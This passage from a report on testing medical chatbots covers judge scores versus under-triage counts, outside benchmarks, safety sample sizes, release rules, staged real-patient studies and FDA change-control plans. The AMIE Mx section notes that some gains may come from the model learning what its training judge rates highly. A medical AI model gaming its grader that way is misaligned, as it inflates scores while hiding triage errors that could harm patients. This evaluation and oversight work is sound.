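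The judge's urgency ratings give a different impression from its count of under-triaged patients. After training, 193 of the 200 conversations scored at least 4 out of 5 for urgency. The rubric defines a 4 as appropriate with minor room for improvement. The judge scored only seven conversations below 4 but flagged nine for under-triage, so in at least two the model advised less urgent care than the case required and still scored 4 or higher. A developer watching only the ratings would have seen the share of conversations scoring at least 4 rise from 90.0% to 96.5% and concluded that triage had improved.

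Developers can learn more from this kind of test by holding back some cases and changing the judge. *Asclepius* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that runs a simulated emergency department. The underlying model stays fixed, but another agent rewrites the first agent's operating manual between shifts, using the results from six batches of patients. Four more batches, with 48 patients in total, are held back from the rewriting.

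On a scale of 1 to 5, the system scored 0.30 points higher than a simpler agent across all ten batches, but only 0.19 higher on the four held-back ones. This implies a gain of about 0.37 on the six batches used to produce the manual, roughly twice the gain on the held-back batches. The difference is consistent with partial overfitting, though with so few patients some of it may be chance. On the held-back batches, only the improvement in critical actions, such as giving the right treatment, was statistically significant.

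Yuan and colleagues also had five judges from three model families score the same records, and all five sets of scores showed the same pattern. Liévin and colleagues report only the training judge's scores for ResidencyRL's in-house cases. Rescoring those conversations with outside judges, as is done to calculate an exploitation rate, would help show whether there really were 28 fewer missed red flags.

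### Other simulators

AgentClinic and CRAFT-MD are public benchmarks that share no cases, patient simulator or scoring method with ResidencyRL's training. Both measure whether the model reaches the correct diagnosis. The closest equivalent for the in-house cases is the share of conversations in which the judge rated the diagnosis at least 4 out of 5.

| Test of diagnosis | Cases | Before training | After training | Change in points |
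|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-house, ordinary | 200 | 86.4% | 88.4% | +2.0 |
| In-house, difficult | 200 | 81.0% | 88.0% | +7.0 |
| AgentClinic, from exam questions | 215 | 81.4% | 85.6% | +4.2 |
| AgentClinic, from hospital records | 200 | 53.5% | 60.0% | +6.5 |
| CRAFT-MD, after an interview, in the model's own words | 1,273 | 58.1% | 62.8% | +4.7 |
| CRAFT-MD, all facts supplied, multiple choice | 1,273 | 94.2% | 93.7% | −0.5 |

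The model's diagnosis improved about as much on outside cases as on in-house ones. If it had merely overfitted, it should have improved hardly at all on the outside cases. The only fall came on a test that requires no interviewing.

Each gain on an outside test is uncertain on its own, however. On the exam-based AgentClinic cases, the trained model got nine more of the 215 diagnoses right, with a p-value of 0.176. If training had made no real difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 18% of the time. For the cases from hospital records, the p-value was 0.079. Liévin and colleagues describe the CRAFT-MD differences as not statistically significant either.

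The most striking in-house improvements were in missed questions and missed red flags, which neither benchmark counts. The outside results make it unlikely that the diagnostic gains come only from overfitting, but they provide little evidence about whether the safety gains do.

### Cases written by clinicians

The cancer cases provide some evidence on safety. Oncologists wrote 300 of them from scratch, and separate groups of clinicians decided on the correct management and reviewed the cases. ResidencyRL's training included no specialist cancer consultations. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored the trained model higher in 42.9% of cases and the starting model higher in 18.6%, with the rest tied. On safety and triage, the figures were 11.1% and 6.8%, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.21).

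Clinicians designed the patients for the 299 telehealth cases, and both models ran inside the same harness, a set of prompts, tools and conversation stages that experts had tuned for the starting model. The harness already made up for many of the starting model's weaknesses, which made further improvement harder to show. The average score on rubrics written for each case still rose from 3.93 to 4.43 out of 5. Safety rose from 4.73 to 4.80, and urgency from 4.74 to 4.80, which was not significant.

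Scores so close to the maximum make it hard to tell a good model from a better one. The safety scale also counts a needless trip to the emergency department as safe, so developers should report needless referrals alongside the safety score.

A benchmark can also lose some of its independence when developers automate it. AMIE Mx, another of ResidencyRL's outside tests, comes from the study in *Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management*, in which patient-actors had three visits with AMIE and three with a doctor, and specialist physicians rated the results. Liévin and colleagues used the study's 120 scenarios but replaced the actors with a simulated patient and the physicians with Gemini 3.1 Pro. The trained model's score rose from 83.7% to 92.2% for communication and from 80.1% to 88.4% for management reasoning, while the combined score for diagnosis and management barely changed (90.4%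 to 90.7%, p = 0.213). The cases and rubrics were new to the model, but Gemini 3.1 Pro had also been the judge in training, so some of the larger gains may come from the model having learned what Gemini tends to rate highly.

### Why clinicians' preference does not establish safety

Clinicians then compared 97 pairs of telehealth consultations without knowing which model had conducted which. They preferred the trained model in 85 cases (87.6%) and the starting model in 10, with two ties. The trained model's clearest advantage was in gathering information, where it won 90.7% of comparisons.

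Clinicians preferred the trained model in 85 of 97 cases, which is the best evidence that training did more than raise the automated judge's scores. The comparison also measures the judge's bias toward the trained model. The automated score favoured the trained model by a median of 0.61 points in those 85 cases, and still favoured it by 0.31 in the 12 cases where clinicians did not prefer it.

The clinicians judged the trained model's management plan safer in 41 cases, less safe in 3 and equally safe in 53. Liévin and colleagues take the ties as a reassuring sign that both models rarely commit obvious safety violations, but two equally dangerous plans would also tie. Suppose one model asks the man with angina twelve good questions, the other asks him three, and both recommend an antacid. A clinician could reasonably prefer the first conversation overall and call the two plans equally safe.

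Preference also depends mostly on typical consultations. If a model gave dangerous advice in one consultation out of 50, there would be a 14% chance that 97 consultations contained no example of it. Even if they contained two, the overall preference would hardly change.

Developers should therefore ask clinicians to judge each conversation on its own, as well as comparing conversations in pairs. The clinicians could answer yes or no to whether a patient who followed the advice might come to serious harm. Two clinicians should answer independently, and a third should settle disagreements.

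Clinicians' comments are also useful because they can identify problems that no rubric covers. In one case, a woman demanded surgery to drain a fistula, an abnormal channel between organs. The starting model accepted her claim and listed a fistula among its main diagnoses. The trained model asked what made her think she had one, and she replied that she didn't. It also kept asking whether she might be pregnant, which affects the choice of scans and treatment, even though she repeatedly dismissed the question. A reviewing physician called this persistence an important safety catch.

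### AMIE's examination with patient-actors

When a person types the patient's answers, the doctor model can no longer rely on patterns in a simulator's answers. Tu and colleagues tested AMIE this way in an OSCE with 159 scenarios from Canada, India and the United Kingdom. Twenty actors played the patients. Each scenario had two text conversations of up to 20 minutes, one with AMIE and the other with one of 20 primary care physicians. The order was random, and the actors did not know which was which. Three specialists, also blinded, rated each pair of consultations and the diagnoses and plans that followed.

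The specialists rated AMIE higher than the doctors on 30 of 32 measures, and the actors did so on 25 of 26. AMIE's diagnoses were also more accurate, even when only the first diagnosis counted. Its lead therefore isn't explained by its longer lists, which had ten possible diagnoses while the doctors' had about five on average.

The two specialist measures without a significant difference were whether the advice to move to a video or in-person visit was appropriate, and whether the consultation was free of invented information. Both bear directly on safety. Most of the ratings concerned communication and empathy, so the result of 30 out of 32 is better evidence of how well AMIE conversed than of how rarely it would harm someone.

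The text format probably helped AMIE. Doctors rarely interview patients by live chat, and these doctors had only two practice sessions. AMIE wrote longer, more structured replies, which may have made it seem more attentive. In *Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations*, Nagda, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested a newer version of AMIE that can see and hear the patient. They compared it across 100 scenarios with ten doctors, who also consulted by video but kept their own cameras off. Clinicians rated AMIE as good as the doctors or better at taking a history, diagnosis, management and physical examination, but the patient-actors preferred the doctors for building rapport and partnership. The two studies used different systems and scenarios, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that some of AMIE's earlier advantage in bedside manner came from making the doctors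 type.

The text study is also limited because its patients were played by medical students, junior doctors and nurse practitioners, who can probably describe symptoms more clearly than most patients. In a separate test with simulated patients, AMIE handled patients with many personalities but diagnosed less accurately when the patient had low English literacy. To find out how serious this is, developers should recruit people with limited English and brief them in their own language, so that they have to find the English words themselves.

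Only 10 of the study's 159 scenarios were designed to involve patients without a new disease, whereas much of primary care consists of ruling disease out. The study therefore can't show how often AMIE would alarm healthy people or send them for needless tests.

To find out where AMIE's diagnostic advantage came from, Tu and colleagues also gave it the transcripts of the doctors' consultations and asked for a diagnosis. AMIE did about as well as it had with its own consultations, and better than the doctors had with theirs. Evidently the doctors had asked good enough questions, and AMIE was better at interpreting the answers. An automated evaluator scored this comparison, but if its scores are right, the OSCE results are not evidence that AMIE's training made it a better interviewer than a doctor.

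### Whether self-play deserves the credit

An ablation experiment removes one part of a system to find out what that part contributes. To isolate the effect of self-play, developers would train two copies of the same model, one with the simulated conversations and one without, and give both the same examination. No published study of AMIE seems to have included this comparison.

Tu and colleagues compared simulated conversations before and after the critic's feedback, and automated ratings improved on the four measures they checked. This shows that the critic improved the training material, but not that training on it made AMIE better with patient-actors. Self-play also added thousands of conditions, and the paper's discussion mentions a filter, left out of its description of the training loop, that removed simulated conversations in which AMIE missed the diagnosis. Any of these could have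 helped, with or without repeated rounds.

A later version of AMIE did just as well with a different method. In *Advancing Conversational Diagnostic AI with Multimodal Reasoning*, Saab, Freyberg and colleagues (2025) built it on the publicly available Gemini 2.0 Flash and added a framework that tracks which patient information the model has, which is missing, and when it should move from questions to a diagnosis. In a blinded OSCE with 105 scenarios, specialists rated it above primary care physicians on 29 of 32 general measures. Self-play may still have helped the older PaLM 2, but a high OSCE score does not prove that it did.

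The comparison in ResidencyRL is cleaner because the two models in the telehealth test differed only in their training. The result supports reinforcement learning in simulation as a whole, but doesn't separate the effects of the cases, the reward and the practice. Lai and colleagues found that Doctor-R1's scores rose steadily as the number of simulated patients in training went from zero to 100,000. This suggests that practice helps, though more patients may also have meant more training.

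*Evolving Interactive Diagnostic Agents in a Virtual Clinical Environment* (2025) has a design that other developers could copy. It compares five versions of a model that orders medical tests:

- the original model
- one that imitates dialogues made from all the training cases
- one that imitates only a few, to learn the format
- one that then practises with a reward for the right diagnosis
- one whose reward also covers the choice of tests

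With this design, developers can see whether practice adds anything to imitation, and whether the more complicated reward is worth having.

Release tests should compare the trained model with the untrained model using a good framework, because repeated training carries risks that better prompts do not. If the untrained model performs as well, developers have little reason to accept those risks.

### How many cases a safety test needs

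In ResidencyRL, the chatbot under-triaged 8 patients before training and 9 after it, but these numbers are too small to show that the rate stayed the same. If we treat the two sets of conversations as separate samples, the 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a fall of about 3.5 percentage points to a rise of about 4.5, so under-triage could have doubled.

The number of cases that each version needs depends on the two error rates that the test should be able to tell apart, *p*₁ and *p*₂:

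*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. For a doubling from 4% to 8%:

*n* = 7.84 × (0.0384 + 0.0736) ÷ 0.0016 = about 550

With only 200 cases per version, the test would detect that doubling about 40% of the time.

| Error rate of the old version | Error rate of the new version | Cases needed per version |
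|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 200 |
| 4% | 8% | 550 |
| 4% | 6% | 1,860 |
| 1% | 2% | 2,310 |

The rarer an error is, the more test cases it takes to detect a doubling in its rate. Testing both versions on the same cases can reduce the number needed, because case difficulty then affects both equally. Running 55 cases ten times each is no substitute for running 550 different cases, since a model that misunderstands a case may fail it all ten times.

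Simulated consultations make tests of this size practical. With patient-actors, 550 conversations of 20 minutes would take about 183 hours for each version, before any specialist read a transcript. Developers will therefore have to estimate error rates mainly in simulation and use a smaller number of actors to check whether the simulation is reliable.

### A release rule

Developers and clinicians should agree on the conditions for release before they see any results. The most important is that a better average never compensates for too many serious errors. The limits below are only examples, and clinicians would have to choose their own for each use.

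| Requirement | Example limit |
|---|---|
| Under-triage in emergencies | At most 12 in 1,000 cases |
| Advice that could cause serious harm in other cases | At most 12 in 1,000 cases |
| Increase in either error over the current version | The 95% confidence interval excludes a rise of 2 percentage points or more |
| Needless emergency referrals among harmless complaints | At most 10% |
| Average quality | No worse than the current version |

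To be 95% confident that the true error rate is below 2%, developers can accept at most about 12 errors in 1,000 cases, an observed rate of 1.2%. Testing the limit on increases takes more cases. If both versions have a true under-triage rate of 4%, developers need about 1,500 cases per version for an 80% chance of ruling out a rise of 2 percentage points.

ResidencyRL's 9 errors in 200 difficult cases would exceed the under-triage limit, although nearly every average improved. The patients in those cases were deliberately misleading, so clinicians might allow a higher error rate for them. Liévin and colleagues do not propose releasing the model based on these results, and say it still needs an OSCE with human actors and studies with patients.

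A new version should stay within the limits when tested on cases written by clinicians as well as cases from the training generator. If it passes only on the generator's cases, it has probably overfitted to them. Developers should also report errors separately for groups such as patients with low English literacy.

The test with patient-actors will usually be too small to show whether error rates are below a set limit. If the chatbot gives any advice in this test that could have seriously harmed a real patient, developers should hold the release until clinicians have worked out why it happened and developers have tested for the same error in many similar cases.

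Developers should not use the final test cases to improve the model. Nagda and colleagues piloted their study on 20 scenarios and used 100 different ones for the main comparison. If a version fails, the next one should be tested on new cases, and the limits should become stricter with each attempt. A version whose true error rate is right at the limit has up to a 5% chance of passing by luck, so with ten such versions, there is up to a 40% chance that at least one passes.

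## Studying the system with real patients

A version of the chatbot that passes its release tests is ready for a study with real patients, as long as other safeguards can stop its mistakes from harming them. Simulated patients and actors follow a case file, but a real patient may misremember a drug, book an appointment about one problem and then raise another, or ignore the advice.

Researchers can proceed in four stages, giving the chatbot more influence over patients' care at each one.

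| Stage | What patients receive | What researchers must show before going further |
|---|---|---|
| Silent running | Normal care, with nobody acting on the chatbot's output | Its advice would rarely have been dangerous, given what the patients turned out to have |
| History-taking under live supervision | A chat that a physician watches, then a normal appointment | Patients can finish the chat, and the physician rarely has to add or correct anything important |
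| Advice reviewed by a clinician | Advice that a clinician has approved or changed | Reviewers catch nearly all the dangerous errors, including missing questions |
| Randomised trial | Either the chatbot service or normal care | Patients who use the chatbot do at least as well |

The researchers have to decide what "rarely" means before they start. The main guidelines for such studies don't define it, because they cover what to report, not which results are good enough. DECIDE-AI is for small early studies of AI that supports clinical decisions. It covers how people used the system, what errors occurred and whether the system changed during the study. CONSORT-AI extends the standard checklist for randomised trials to include the version tested and an analysis of its errors. CHART is for studies of chatbots that give health advice, and its items include which model and prompts the researchers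 used. A study could follow all the relevant items and still find that a chatbot is dangerous, and legal approval is a separate matter.

### Silent running

Silent running is straightforward for software that reads X-rays, because it can read the same image as the doctor. A chatbot normally has to talk to the patient, but researchers can give it the transcript of a real consultation, store its diagnosis and advice where nobody treating the patient will see them, and check them against the patient's records some weeks later.

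This tests how well the chatbot interprets a history that a doctor has taken. To assess its questions too, researchers can stop the transcript at several points and prompt the chatbot for its next question. Clinicians can then judge whether it would have reached the decisive question, although they can't know how the patient would have answered the chatbot's questions.

The follow-up has to go beyond the original doctor's notes. If the doctor and the chatbot both mistook angina for reflux, checking the chatbot's diagnosis against the notes won't reveal the error, but a hospital admission three weeks later would.

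### The AMIE clinic study

Google and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, a Boston hospital, have tested AMIE under live supervision. Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) reported the study in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, released as a preprint in March. *The Lancet* published it in October (Schaekermann, 2026, *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships*). Alphabet, Google's parent company, funded the study.

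The study does not test training on simulated conversations, because the version of AMIE used in the clinic was Gemini 2.5 Pro "without any domain-specific fine-tuning". Its developers had used simulated patients and experts' comments to improve its prompts and the stages of its interview, but this did not change the model's weights. Brodeur and colleagues write in their discussion that AMIE has been trained to recommend emergency care when necessary, but the studies they cite for this used earlier versions.

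The study ran from April to November 2025 in a primary care practice with about 40,000 patients. Participants were adults who had booked an urgent care appointment for a single complaint, and triage staff had already decided that they did not need emergency care. Their primary language had to be English, and they needed a computer because the supervision did not work on a phone. The researchers excluded patients known to be pregnant and those with mental health complaints.

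Up to five days before the appointment, each participant had a text chat with AMIE about their complaint. AMIE asked questions, summarised the information it had gathered, and ended by suggesting possible diagnoses to discuss with the doctor. The doctor received the transcript and a summary. As a silent test, AMIE also wrote a management plan, which the researchers stored without showing it to the patient or the doctor.

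One of seven physicians watched each chat live through screen sharing. The physician had to stop the chat if there was an immediate concern about harm to the patient or others, if the chat seriously distressed the patient or could lead to clinical harm, or if the patient asked to stop. Afterwards the physician talked to the patient and corrected any errors. The researchers began with ten patients, then paused recruitment to read every transcript.

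Of 114 patients who started, 100 finished the chat. Seven dropped out because of technical problems on their side or departures from the protocol, and five because the system failed. The other two wanted help with problems the study excluded, one related to pregnancy and one to mental health, which could not be seen from the complaints they had booked with. A chatbot that developers have approved only for certain complaints will therefore get patients with other complaints, and has to recognise these cases and hand the patients over.

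Two of the 100 then missed their appointments, which left 98 for the analysis. One was out of state on the day of her video appointment and the other had recovered, and neither was harmed.

No supervisor stopped a chat. On three occasions, a supervisor did add or correct something:

- asking about symptoms to rule out a possible emergency, which the patient did not have
- explaining when the patient should seek emergency care
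- correcting AMIE's statement that a past operation was still to come

*Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (Live Well News, 2026) gives a higher figure, with physicians correcting or adding to as many as six chats. Even the lower figure of three is informative, because two of those remarks concerned emergencies. A supervisor who asks an extra question to rule out an emergency presumably thinks the chatbot left a gap, and unasked questions were also the most common failure in ResidencyRL's difficult simulated cases. None of the remarks counted as a safety stop, so the absence of stops doesn't show that there were no safety problems.

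### How good AMIE's diagnoses and plans were

Eight weeks after the appointment, three physicians who had not seen AMIE's output read each patient's records and settled on a final diagnosis. Two of them then compared it with AMIE's list, counting either an exact match or a very close diagnosis as correct.

| Position of the final diagnosis on AMIE's list | Cases (of 98) |
|---|---|
| First | 55 (56%) |
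| In the first three | 73 (75%) |
| In the first seven | 88 (90%) |

For a chat without a physical examination, test results or medical records, this is a good result. However, some of the agreement may have arisen because AMIE's list influenced the doctors. The researchers sent the list to each patient's doctor before the appointment, and in 52 cases the final diagnosis rested on a clinician's judgement because no diagnostic test had confirmed it. AMIE's accuracy was somewhat lower, though still high, in the 46 cases that a test had confirmed. One of the two physicians who did the matching had been a visiting researcher at Google for part of the study. Independent physicians could repeat the matching from the stored lists.

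A percentage of correct diagnoses also gives every miss the same weight. The ten cases in which the final diagnosis was missing from the list matter most for safety. For each one, researchers should report how urgent the illness was and whether AMIE's advice would have delayed treatment.

Eight physicians, three per case, then rated the diagnoses and plans without being told which came from AMIE and which from the doctors. They found no significant difference in the quality of the diagnoses or in the appropriateness and safety of the plans, but they rated the doctors' plans more practical (p = 0.003) and more cost-effective (p = 0.004). AMIE tended to list more diseases than the doctors did. Brodeur and colleagues suggest that its lack of context led to the broader lists and less cost-effective plans.

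The comparison was fairer to doctors than the patient-actor study by Tu and colleagues, in which doctors had to type. Here the doctors even had an advantage, because they could examine the patient and read both the records and AMIE's transcript. But a study of 98 patients can miss a real difference, so the similar safety ratings don't show that the plans were equally safe.

The blinding was also imperfect. Raters made a guess about which output was AMIE's in 84% of cases, and about 70% of those guesses were right (59% of all cases). Raters who recognise AMIE's style could favour it or mark it down.

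Patients' attitudes to AI improved after the chat, and most would use AMIE again. But fewer than half thought it would keep their information confidential or seemed honest and trustworthy. They consistently gave it lower ratings for trust than actors had in earlier studies. Physicians also rated AMIE's empathy and its handling of patients' concerns higher than the patients did. Developers who rely on actors and physicians to judge these qualities will probably overestimate them.

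The doctors returned surveys for 60 of the 98 appointments, but for 16 of those they had not had a chance to read the transcript or summary. For the other 44, they found the material helpful in 33 and somewhat harmful in one. In interviews, doctors said that patients arrived better prepared, which left more time for discussion. The title of Google's announcement, about improving relationships between patients and physicians, seems to be based on comments like these. The study had no comparison group, so nobody can tell how the same appointments would have gone without AMIE.

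### What 98 patients without a safety stop can show

If an event has a true rate of *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* patients is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The highest rate that is still compatible with seeing none, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For 98 patients the answer is 3.0%. A quick approximation is 3 ÷ *n*.

| Patients with no event | Highest compatible rate |
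|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 98 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The study therefore can't rule out that about one chat in 33 would require a stop. If the true rate were 1%, there would still be a 37% chance of seeing no stops in 98 patients. To rule out a rate of 1 in 1,000, researchers need about 3,000 patients with no stops, or about 4,700 if there is one stop.

The table has a row for 50 patients because the researchers changed the model halfway through. AMIE had become slow, so after 50 chats they replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro with the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash. They expected the change to make little difference, and their main results combine the two models. The safety of each model on its own can be judged from only about 50 chats.

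Even the 3% figure applies only to patients like those in the study. The participants were younger than the clinic's urgent care patients overall, more than half of whom were over 60. The researchers also recruited only people who triage staff had already decided did not need emergency care. Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge that AMIE's ability to direct real patients to emergency care "remains unstudied".

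To be 95% confident that a chatbot under-triages fewer than 5% of emergencies, researchers need 59 emergencies in a row with no such error. If one patient in 50 has an emergency, that takes about 2,950 patients. Silent running is the best way to collect so many, because it needs no live supervisor and puts nobody at risk. It should take place somewhere that receives emergencies, such as a telephone advice line.

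### Why supervision also hides errors

Live supervision was the right choice for a first study, but it makes the results better than they would be without it, because the supervisor corrects mistakes before they have consequences. If a patient leaves the chat unsure when to call an ambulance and the supervisor explains, the patient's records eight weeks later will show nothing wrong. Every patient also had an appointment with a doctor within days, so good outcomes in such a study result from the combined work of the chatbot, the supervisor and the doctor.

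Supervisors can also miss the chatbot's mistakes. An omitted question is harder to notice than a false statement, which appears on the screen, and the supervisor does not know the diagnosis either. In the angina example, a physician watching the man describe a burning feeling after meals might find the chatbot's talk of reflux reasonable.

With no stops in 98 patients, the upper limit of 3% applies only to errors that supervisors notice and act on. If they act on only half of the dangerous errors, the limit for all dangerous errors is about 6%. Researchers can estimate the share that supervisors act on by having them watch simulated chats in which clinicians have planted errors, including leaving out questions that should have been asked.

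Patients may behave differently too, because they know a physician is watching. Brodeur and colleagues think this probably discouraged participants from challenging AMIE with things they had read online. At home, a patient might argue for half an hour that his chest pain is only heartburn. Persistent disagreement like this is known to change chatbots' diagnoses.

Supervisors should record every moment when they wanted to say something, even if it was minor, along with the time and the reason. Once the final diagnoses are known, a second group of physicians should read the transcripts and look for questions that would have revealed those diagnoses sooner.

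The chatbot's own confidence is a poor guide to which conversations need attention. Brodeur and colleagues found that AMIE's confidence rose during conversations but was unrelated to whether its diagnosis was right. In successful conversations, AMIE had usually included the correct diagnosis early, and its diagnoses improved with further questions. In unsuccessful ones they did not improve, a pattern the researchers compare to premature closure in doctors.

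### Advice that a clinician reviews afterwards

Having physicians watch every chat live takes too much of their time in large studies. If a chat takes 20 minutes, watching 3,000 of them takes 1,000 hours. Physicians spend less time if the chatbot takes the history alone and sends its proposed diagnosis and plan to a physician, who decides what to tell the patient.

Google has tried this with AMIE in simulation. Brodeur and colleagues describe a version that ended each conversation once it had taken a sufficient history and gave its diagnoses and plan only to an overseeing physician. It prepared this material better than nurse practitioners, physician assistants and primary care physicians did. This supports trying the arrangement with patients, but a simulation can't show how carefully a busy physician will read a case after reviewing dozens of others that day.

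In the clinic study, doctors had not read the transcript in about a quarter of the surveyed cases, which is some reason for concern. Delays in sending the documents explain part of the problem, and the patients were about to see the doctor anyway. But if the doctor's review had been the only safeguard, those cases would have had none. A system that relies on review should not be able to release advice until a clinician has opened the transcript and made a decision.

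A physician's review is not enough if the physician simply accepts the chatbot's conclusion. The supervisors in the clinic study warned about this tendency, called anchoring. Researchers can measure it by randomly assigning whether reviewers see the chatbot's diagnosis immediately or give their own first in each case. If reviewers miss more when they see the chatbot's diagnosis first, the screen should hide it until they have entered their own.

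A tidy summary can also hide a poor interview. A reviewer who reads "burning discomfort, sometimes worse after meals" has no reason to suspect angina. For each complaint, the software should list the decisive questions the chatbot did not ask, so the reviewer can contact the patient and ask them.

The important measure at this stage is how many dangerous errors reach patients despite review. If the chatbot makes a dangerous error in 2% of consultations and reviewers catch 80% of those errors, one patient in 250 still receives dangerous advice. Researchers can measure how many errors reviewers catch by adding simulated cases with known errors to the review queue, with the reviewers' agreement.

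Physician review can be too slow in an emergency. Alan Health, whose chatbot Mo gives health advice, requires a physician to rate each of Mo's replies within 15 minutes. Although that is quick enough for a rash, it is much too slow for a heart attack. When a chatbot detects a possible emergency, it should alert the reviewer and, at the same time, tell the patient to call an ambulance immediately.

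### Larger studies, and a trained system

The study of SymptomAI, a chatbot for people with new symptoms, included 13,917 people, far more than AMIE's clinic study. According to a comparison by Liévin and colleagues, the chatbot interviewed Fitbit app users in conversations of at most six turns and could use data from their wearable devices. The comparison lists SymptomAI as a prompted system, meaning that its developers wrote instructions for an existing model without updating its weights. Like the AMIE clinic study, the SymptomAI study therefore provides no evidence about training on simulated conversations.

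If researchers in a study of that size knew what had happened to all 13,917 people and none had come to harm, they could rule out a rate of harm above about 1 in 4,600. But the calculation counts only people whose outcomes are known. If researchers could trace only 1,000 people and none of those had come to harm, the limit would be about 1 in 330. App users can stop replying at any time, and those who became seriously ill may be less likely to answer a follow-up message. People who own a fitness tracker may also differ from typical patients in age, income and health.

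DoctorAgent-RL is closer to the systems this report covers, since Feng and colleagues trained it by reinforcement learning with a simulated patient. Liévin and colleagues note that its developers also tested its questioning with real patients. That test is useful because asking good questions is the skill that simulated practice is supposed to teach, and the one most likely to suffer when real patients answer more vaguely than simulated ones. It still falls far short of showing that patients are safe if they follow the system's advice. Nobody has yet tested ResidencyRL's trained model with patients.

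The supervised stage should include a comparison between the trained system and the version from before it was trained on simulated conversations. Researchers could randomly assign each patient to one of the two versions, with the same prompts and supervision, and count the decisive findings each version obtains before giving its assessment. Serious harm is too rare to compare in a few hundred patients, but missed questions are common enough. If the trained version asks better questions than the earlier one with simulated patients but not with real patients, it has probably overfitted to the simulator.

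### A randomised trial with patient outcomes

Accurate diagnoses do not guarantee that patients benefit. Before language models, several computer programs could suggest diagnoses about as well as expert panels, yet Brodeur and colleagues conclude that these programs had little effect on patient care. Doctors may already have thought of the right disease, or a good suggestion may come after the doctor has decided what to do. Only a comparison with normal care can show whether using the chatbot changes what happens to patients.

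Some medical chatbots have been tested in randomised trials, but none of the three trials described here shows whether a chatbot's diagnostic advice helps or harms people who are ill. Brodeur and colleagues cite a trial by Tao and colleagues, published in January 2026, in which a chatbot interviewed patients before they saw a specialist. The chatbot made consultations more efficient, and patients felt that their care was better coordinated. A trial published in 2025 tested Therabot, a chatbot for mental health treatment, while staff monitored all its responses. Bean and colleagues also randomised their participants, but the participants worked from written scenarios instead of seeking advice about their own illnesses.

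A trial that did so would need a main outcome that matters to patients, such as death, an emergency admission that earlier treatment could have prevented, or serious harm from a delayed diagnosis. A panel that does not know which group a patient was in should decide whether each event qualifies. The researchers should also count unnecessary emergency visits and tests.

Such outcomes are rare, so the trial has to be large. Suppose 1% of patients in normal care come to serious harm, and the researchers want to exclude a rise of half a percentage point. If the chatbot is in fact exactly as safe, the number needed in each group for an 80% chance of success is:

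*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.01 × 0.99 ÷ 0.005² = about 6,200

The trial needs more patients if the researchers randomise doctors instead of patients. They have good reason to randomise doctors, because a doctor who has read the chatbot's histories for some patients may then ask the other patients different questions. But patients of the same doctor tend to have similar outcomes, so each extra patient adds less information. With 50 patients per doctor and a correlation of 0.02 between their outcomes, the researchers must multiply the number of patients by 1 + 49 × 0.02, or about two, which brings it to more than 12,000 in each group.

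The analysis should count everyone assigned to the chatbot as part of that group, including those who give up halfway. People who abandon a chat may be older, sicker or less fluent in English, and leaving them out would make the service look safer than it is. The trial should also admit the kinds of patients that the AMIE study left out, if the service is meant for them. Many will have only a phone, and some will be pregnant or depressed. If the chatbot has not passed the earlier stages with such patients, both the trial and the service should exclude them.

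An independent committee should review serious events as they happen and have the power to stop the trial. The model's weights, prompts and any stored experience should stay fixed throughout. If the developers have to replace the model, as they did halfway through the AMIE study, the researchers should report results for each version separately and recruit enough new patients to evaluate the replacement on its own.

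## Approving and monitoring a model that keeps being retrained

A trial large enough to measure serious harm can take years, and developers can train many newer versions of a doctor model in that time. The trial's results apply only to the version its patients used. Requiring a new trial after every round of training would keep patients on versions with known faults, but requiring nothing further would let developers release any number of untested versions after one good trial. Regulators have therefore tried to separate the changes that developers can test on their own from those that need a new review.

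### When a version counts as new

A version of a chatbot includes everything that can change its advice: the weights, the prompts, the tools, any stored experience, and the settings for generating text. If developers change any of these, they have a new version, even if the product keeps its name. Whether the new version needs a new trial depends on what the change could affect.

| Change | What could go wrong | Evidence needed before release |
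|---|---|---|
| New wording, such as simpler questions | Patients understand a question differently and give a different answer | The fixed safety tests and a small comparison with people |
| New case mix, such as more heart attacks without chest pain | More needless referrals, or worse results for other diseases | The full release test, with separate results for the added cases and for everything else |
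| New reward, such as a penalty for long conversations | Almost any behaviour could change | The full release test and a new supervised study with patients |

Rewording a chatbot's questions can change how patients answer. A man who feels tightness in his chest, for example, may say no when asked about pain. Editing a prompt leaves the model's weights unchanged, but fine-tuning on reworded conversations changes them and can also alter the medical content. When Ibrahim and colleagues trained models to sound warmer, the models made more factual mistakes. Developers who change the wording by fine-tuning should therefore run the full release test.

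Developers change the case mix to change the model's diagnoses. If they add many cases of heart attack without chest pain, the model may recognise more of them but also send more people with ordinary nausea to hospital, so the test has to count both.

A model retrained with a new reward needs the most evidence before approval. A penalty for long conversations might make the model repeat itself less, or it might make the model skip the question that would reveal angina, and developers can't tell which from the reward formula. Patient results from earlier versions are a poor guide to how the new version will behave.

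### What the FDA can approve in advance

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software for diagnosing or treating disease as a medical device. A manufacturer normally needs to file a new submission before making a change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. If the FDA has authorised a predetermined change control plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make the changes in that plan without another submission.

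The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) recommends that a developer's plan describe each planned change, explain how the developer will make and test it, and assess the benefits and risks. The current 2025 edition keeps these three parts.

The FDA recommends including only a few specific changes. Retraining on new data can qualify if the patients and the type of input stay the same. Accepting the same kind of data from new equipment can also qualify, as can improving performance for a group of patients the device already covers.

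In one of the guidance's hypothetical examples, a manufacturer wants to retrain its software for monitoring hospital patients to give fewer false alarms. Its plan allows the update only if false alarms fall significantly and the software's ability to detect a deteriorating patient stays within a set margin of the original version's. A chatbot developer could write a similar plan, allowing an update only if it reduces needless emergency referrals and keeps the rate of missed emergencies within a set margin of the first authorised version's.

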